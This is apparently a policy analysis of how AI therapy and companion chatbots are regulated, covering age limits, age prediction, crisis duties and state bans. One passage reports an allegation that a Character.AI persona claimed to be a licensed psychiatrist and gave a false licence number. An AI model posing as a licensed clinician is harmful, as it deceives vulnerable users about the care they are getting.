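On 18 August 2026 the FDA also published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. It proposes judging risk by how independently a device acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. It also suggests testing devices somewhat as medical schools test doctors, with examinations followed by clinical practice. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA is considering two questions that matter for therapy: whether to accept more uncertainty before sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards, and whether a "talk to your doctor" disclaimer makes a chatbot's advice less directive. The paper is not a policy, and public comments closed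 on 19 October.

### Age limits

Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, announced on 29 October 2025 that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November, which gave teenagers who relied on a character 27 days' notice. In the meantime, it limited under-18s to two hours of chat a day and gradually lowered the limit. The company said that regulators and safety experts had raised questions about how such chats affect teenagers even when its content filters work perfectly. This reason is unusually broad because it covers possible harm from the relationship itself, not just from what the characters say.

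OpenAI has kept teenagers on ChatGPT but restricted what they can do. Since 29 September 2025, parents have been able to link their account to a teenager's, set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable and turn off features such as memory. OpenAI may also alert parents if it detects signs of acute distress. These controls work only if the teenager accepts the link, and a teenager hiding a crisis from their parents may refuse.

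In January 2026 OpenAI began to predict users' ages from signals such as the times of day they use ChatGPT and how long they have had an account. If it is unsure, it applies the restrictions for minors, as it should under a conservative threshold, and an adult can remove them by submitting a selfie or identity document. In March, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the system had at one point classified about 12% of minors as adults, an error that would give them the adult version.

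OpenAI could catch more minors by treating more doubtful cases as under 18, but it would also restrict more adults. Suppose that 10% of 100 million users are minors, and that the system catches 88% of them but wrongly flags 5% of adults. It would restrict 8.8 million minors and 4.5 million adults, so about a third of those restricted would be adults. The 5% is invented, because OpenAI does not appear to have published the real figure.

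Age prediction also affected OpenAI's plan for an "adult mode" that would allow erotic conversations:

| Date | Plan | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Launch in December | To "treat adult users like adults" |
| December 2025 | Launch in early 2026 | Age prediction needed to improve |
| Early March 2026 | Postponed without a new date | Other work mattered to more users |
| Late March 2026 | Shelved indefinitely, according to the *Financial Times* | More research on explicit chats and emotional attachment |

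The December delay is a good example of a gate, since OpenAI held back a feature until a safeguard was ready. But OpenAI did not say what error rate would be low enough, so an outsider could not have told whether the age prediction had passed. By March, the company's stated reason for the delay had changed from safety to priorities.

### Duties while people use a chatbot

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, and New York's companion law, in force since November 2025, do not require companies to prove that their chatbots are safe. They impose duties on companies during use. China's rules on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. The draft that its internet regulator published in December 2025 went considerably further than either American law:

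| | California | New York | China's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure that it is AI | If a reasonable person might think it human, and always to known minors | At the start and at least every three hours | Prominently, with reminders at login and when a user seems dependent |
| Crisis | A published protocol that includes referral to crisis services | A protocol to detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to help | A person takes over and contacts a guardian or emergency contact |
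| Long sessions | For known minors, a reminder every three hours to take a break | The three-hourly notice | A reminder to pause after two hours |

Reminders are easy to provide but probably do little to reduce emotional reliance. Someone who talks to a chatbot for two hours every evening will never reach the three-hour reminder, and most people who grow attached to a chatbot already know it isn't human.

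From July 2027, companies covered by California's law must report how often they referred users to crisis services. This count will not show how often the software failed to refer someone who needed help, or whether the users it referred contacted those services.

The human takeover in China's draft is the strongest of these safeguards and by far the most expensive. OpenAI estimates that roughly 1.2 million ChatGPT users a week show signs of suicidal intent. If a trained person spent 20 minutes with each of them, the work would take 400,000 hours a week, or 10,000 full-time staff. Contacting a relative can also make things worse for someone in danger at home.

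On 28 October 2026 New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a stricter chatbot law for minors, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Indian Express' *How New York’s proposed law restricts AI chatbot interaction with children* (2026) describes its 12 categories of prohibited features. A chatbot may not tell a minor that it has emotions, imply a personal relationship, flatter the minor or encourage secrecy. Companies must also apply the rules to any user they haven't confirmed is an adult, and they face penalties of up to $25,000 per violation, according to El Cronista's *NY bans AI chatbots from pretending to be human with kids* (2026).

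This law targets the features that seem to cause attachment, which is more promising than another reminder. But it doesn't define flattery. In Boston 25 News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum asked where "ordinary conversational responsiveness ends".

The law's limit on memory could also backfire. It bars a chatbot from using what a minor told it about their health in an earlier session, so the chatbot might fail to connect a mention of suicidal thoughts on Tuesday with a goodbye message on Wednesday. A company may be able to solve this with a separate safety monitor, because the law restricts what the chatbot generates. It would be better if the state explicitly allowed this in the rules it can still adopt.

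### Illinois and other bans

In August 2025 Illinois banned companies from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. The state can impose fines of up to $10,000 per violation.

Under the ban, a therapist may still use AI for scheduling, billing and, if the patient consents, notes from recorded sessions. AI may also draft a treatment plan if the therapist reviews and approves it. But it may not talk to patients as a therapist would or detect their emotions, even under supervision. The law exempts religious counselling, peer support and self-help material that doesn't claim to be therapy.

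Other states have made different choices, which The National Law Review's *AI in Psychotherapy* (2026) compares:

- Nevada bars companies from offering AI mental health chatbots or claiming that AI can provide psychotherapy.
- Maine, Rhode Island and Vermont require psychotherapy to come from a qualified professional.
- Colorado bars companies from presenting AI as a therapist, and will stop health plans from paying for AI psychotherapy.
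- Tennessee bars companies from presenting AI as a therapist, but goes no further.
- Utah permits mental health chatbots that disclose that they are AI.

Companies in Colorado and Tennessee can still offer AI therapy chatbots if they don't call the chatbots therapists. *The AI Doctor Will See You Now* (2026), by lawyers writing in The Legal 500, therefore overstates the law when it counts both among five states that banned such chatbots in 2026.

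States can also use older laws. In May 2026 Pennsylvania's medical board filed a complaint against the company behind Character.AI over a character called Emilie, which allegedly claimed to be a licensed psychiatrist and gave a false licence number. The company says its characters are fictional and that it tells users so.

California nearly joined the states with bans, but in September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 903, which would have prohibited companies from offering psychotherapy through chatbots. He objected that it would require clinicians to approve even routine screening decisions, though he invited a narrower bill. SB 903's author plans to try again in the session that opens on 7 December.

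Another way to regulate AI in health care is to reduce human review in stages, as in one of Utah's pilots, for acne prescriptions. Doctors review every prescription at first and at least 10% in the final stage. The company can advance only if the AI agrees with the doctors 95% of the time and never misses a condition that should stop the prescription. A state could set similar thresholds for AI therapy, though agreement is harder to measure in a conversation than in an acne prescription.

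### What Congress has added

Congress does not appear to have passed a law on companion or therapy chatbots by early December 2026. PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026) reports that the House approved a children's online safety package in June. According to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*, a Senate committee advanced four proposals, some of them on chatbots, and several senators called the House package "toothless". A separate bipartisan bill, the SAFE KIDS Act, would set national rules for chatbots that children use.

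The White House, by contrast, urged Congress in March 2026 to override state laws on AI, according to The National Law Review's *Today's Goldilocks Problem* (2026). Its complaint that these laws form a patchwork has some basis, because a company that operates nationally must now follow several definitions of therapy and of a companion. But if Congress overrode the state laws without replacing them, most users would lose the only rules written for these chatbots.

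### An adult in crisis at night

Suppose a 40-year-old man who has lost his job opens a general chatbot at 2 a.m. and types that he doesn't want to be alive.

Requiring clinical proof doesn't help him, because the chatbot's maker doesn't claim to treat depression. The products in the FDA's pilot don't help him either. Limbic offers scheduled sessions to Medicare patients, most of whom are over 65, and SonderMind's app isn't meant for people who are suicidal.

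Age limits could also affect adults. If the software mistakes an adult for a minor, it may restrict the conversation, and the user is unlikely to look for identification at that moment. In New York, from January, the rules for minors will apply to adults unless the company has already confirmed their age.

The Illinois ban doesn't apply to the general chatbot as long as nobody offers it as therapy. But the ban may have removed a dedicated app he would otherwise have used. That would leave him worse off if the app would have handled his message better than the general chatbot.

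Only the duties that apply during use are likely to help. California's broad definition of a companion chatbot may cover a general assistant, in which case the company needs a crisis protocol. New York's companion law is less certain to cover one, because it applies to systems designed to simulate a sustained relationship. Even where a law applies, the company could comply by showing the user a telephone number he has already decided not to call.

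A better rule would require companies to test therapy and companion chatbots before release. By the formula for failure-free testing, about 300 varied test conversations without a dangerous reply would show, with 95% confidence, that a chatbot replies dangerously in fewer than 1% of such conversations. These tests would be inexpensive for a large developer. California moved partway toward such a rule in September 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed a law requiring chatbot developers to assess risks to children and submit to independent audits. Adults would benefit if the audits covered them too.

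### Whether strict rules push people elsewhere

Critics of bans and clinical requirements argue that they restrict the companies that say they offer therapy and leave people with chatbots that were not designed for it. Some companies have responded by closing or relabelling their products. Woebot, a therapy app that mostly used replies its staff had written, closed in June 2025, and its founder partly blamed the difficulty and expense of getting FDA authorisation. Another app, Earkick, had stopped calling its chatbot a counsellor and started calling it a chatbot for self care, according to a September 2025 Associated Press report, but the product stayed much the same.

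It is less clear how many users have moved from therapy apps to general chatbots. GAO reports that nearly a fifth of Americans aged 12 to 21 used a chatbot for mental health advice in 2025. Most state bans came later, so they can't explain much of that use. General chatbots are free, familiar and always available, and many people would probably choose them even if every therapy app were legal.

Whether a ban on therapy apps increases harm depends on how many users switch to a general chatbot and how dangerous that chatbot is. Suppose a therapy app seriously harms 2 in every 1,000 users and a general chatbot would seriously harm 4 in every 1,000 of the same people. A ban would increase the number of people harmed if more than half of the app's users switched. If the chatbot were as dangerous as the app, a ban could not increase that number, though it would still deprive people of any benefit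 they got from the app. Nobody has measured these rates. Researchers could begin by asking people in Illinois and in a neighbouring state without a ban what they now use when they are distressed.

The charge is persuasive against rules that depend on what a company claims, because these penalise companies for being honest about a product's purpose, but it is much weaker against rules on what a chatbot does. If Illinois required every chatbot that discusses suicide with its residents to pass the same crisis tests, a company would gain nothing by calling its product self care, and people who switched to a general chatbot would keep the same protection.
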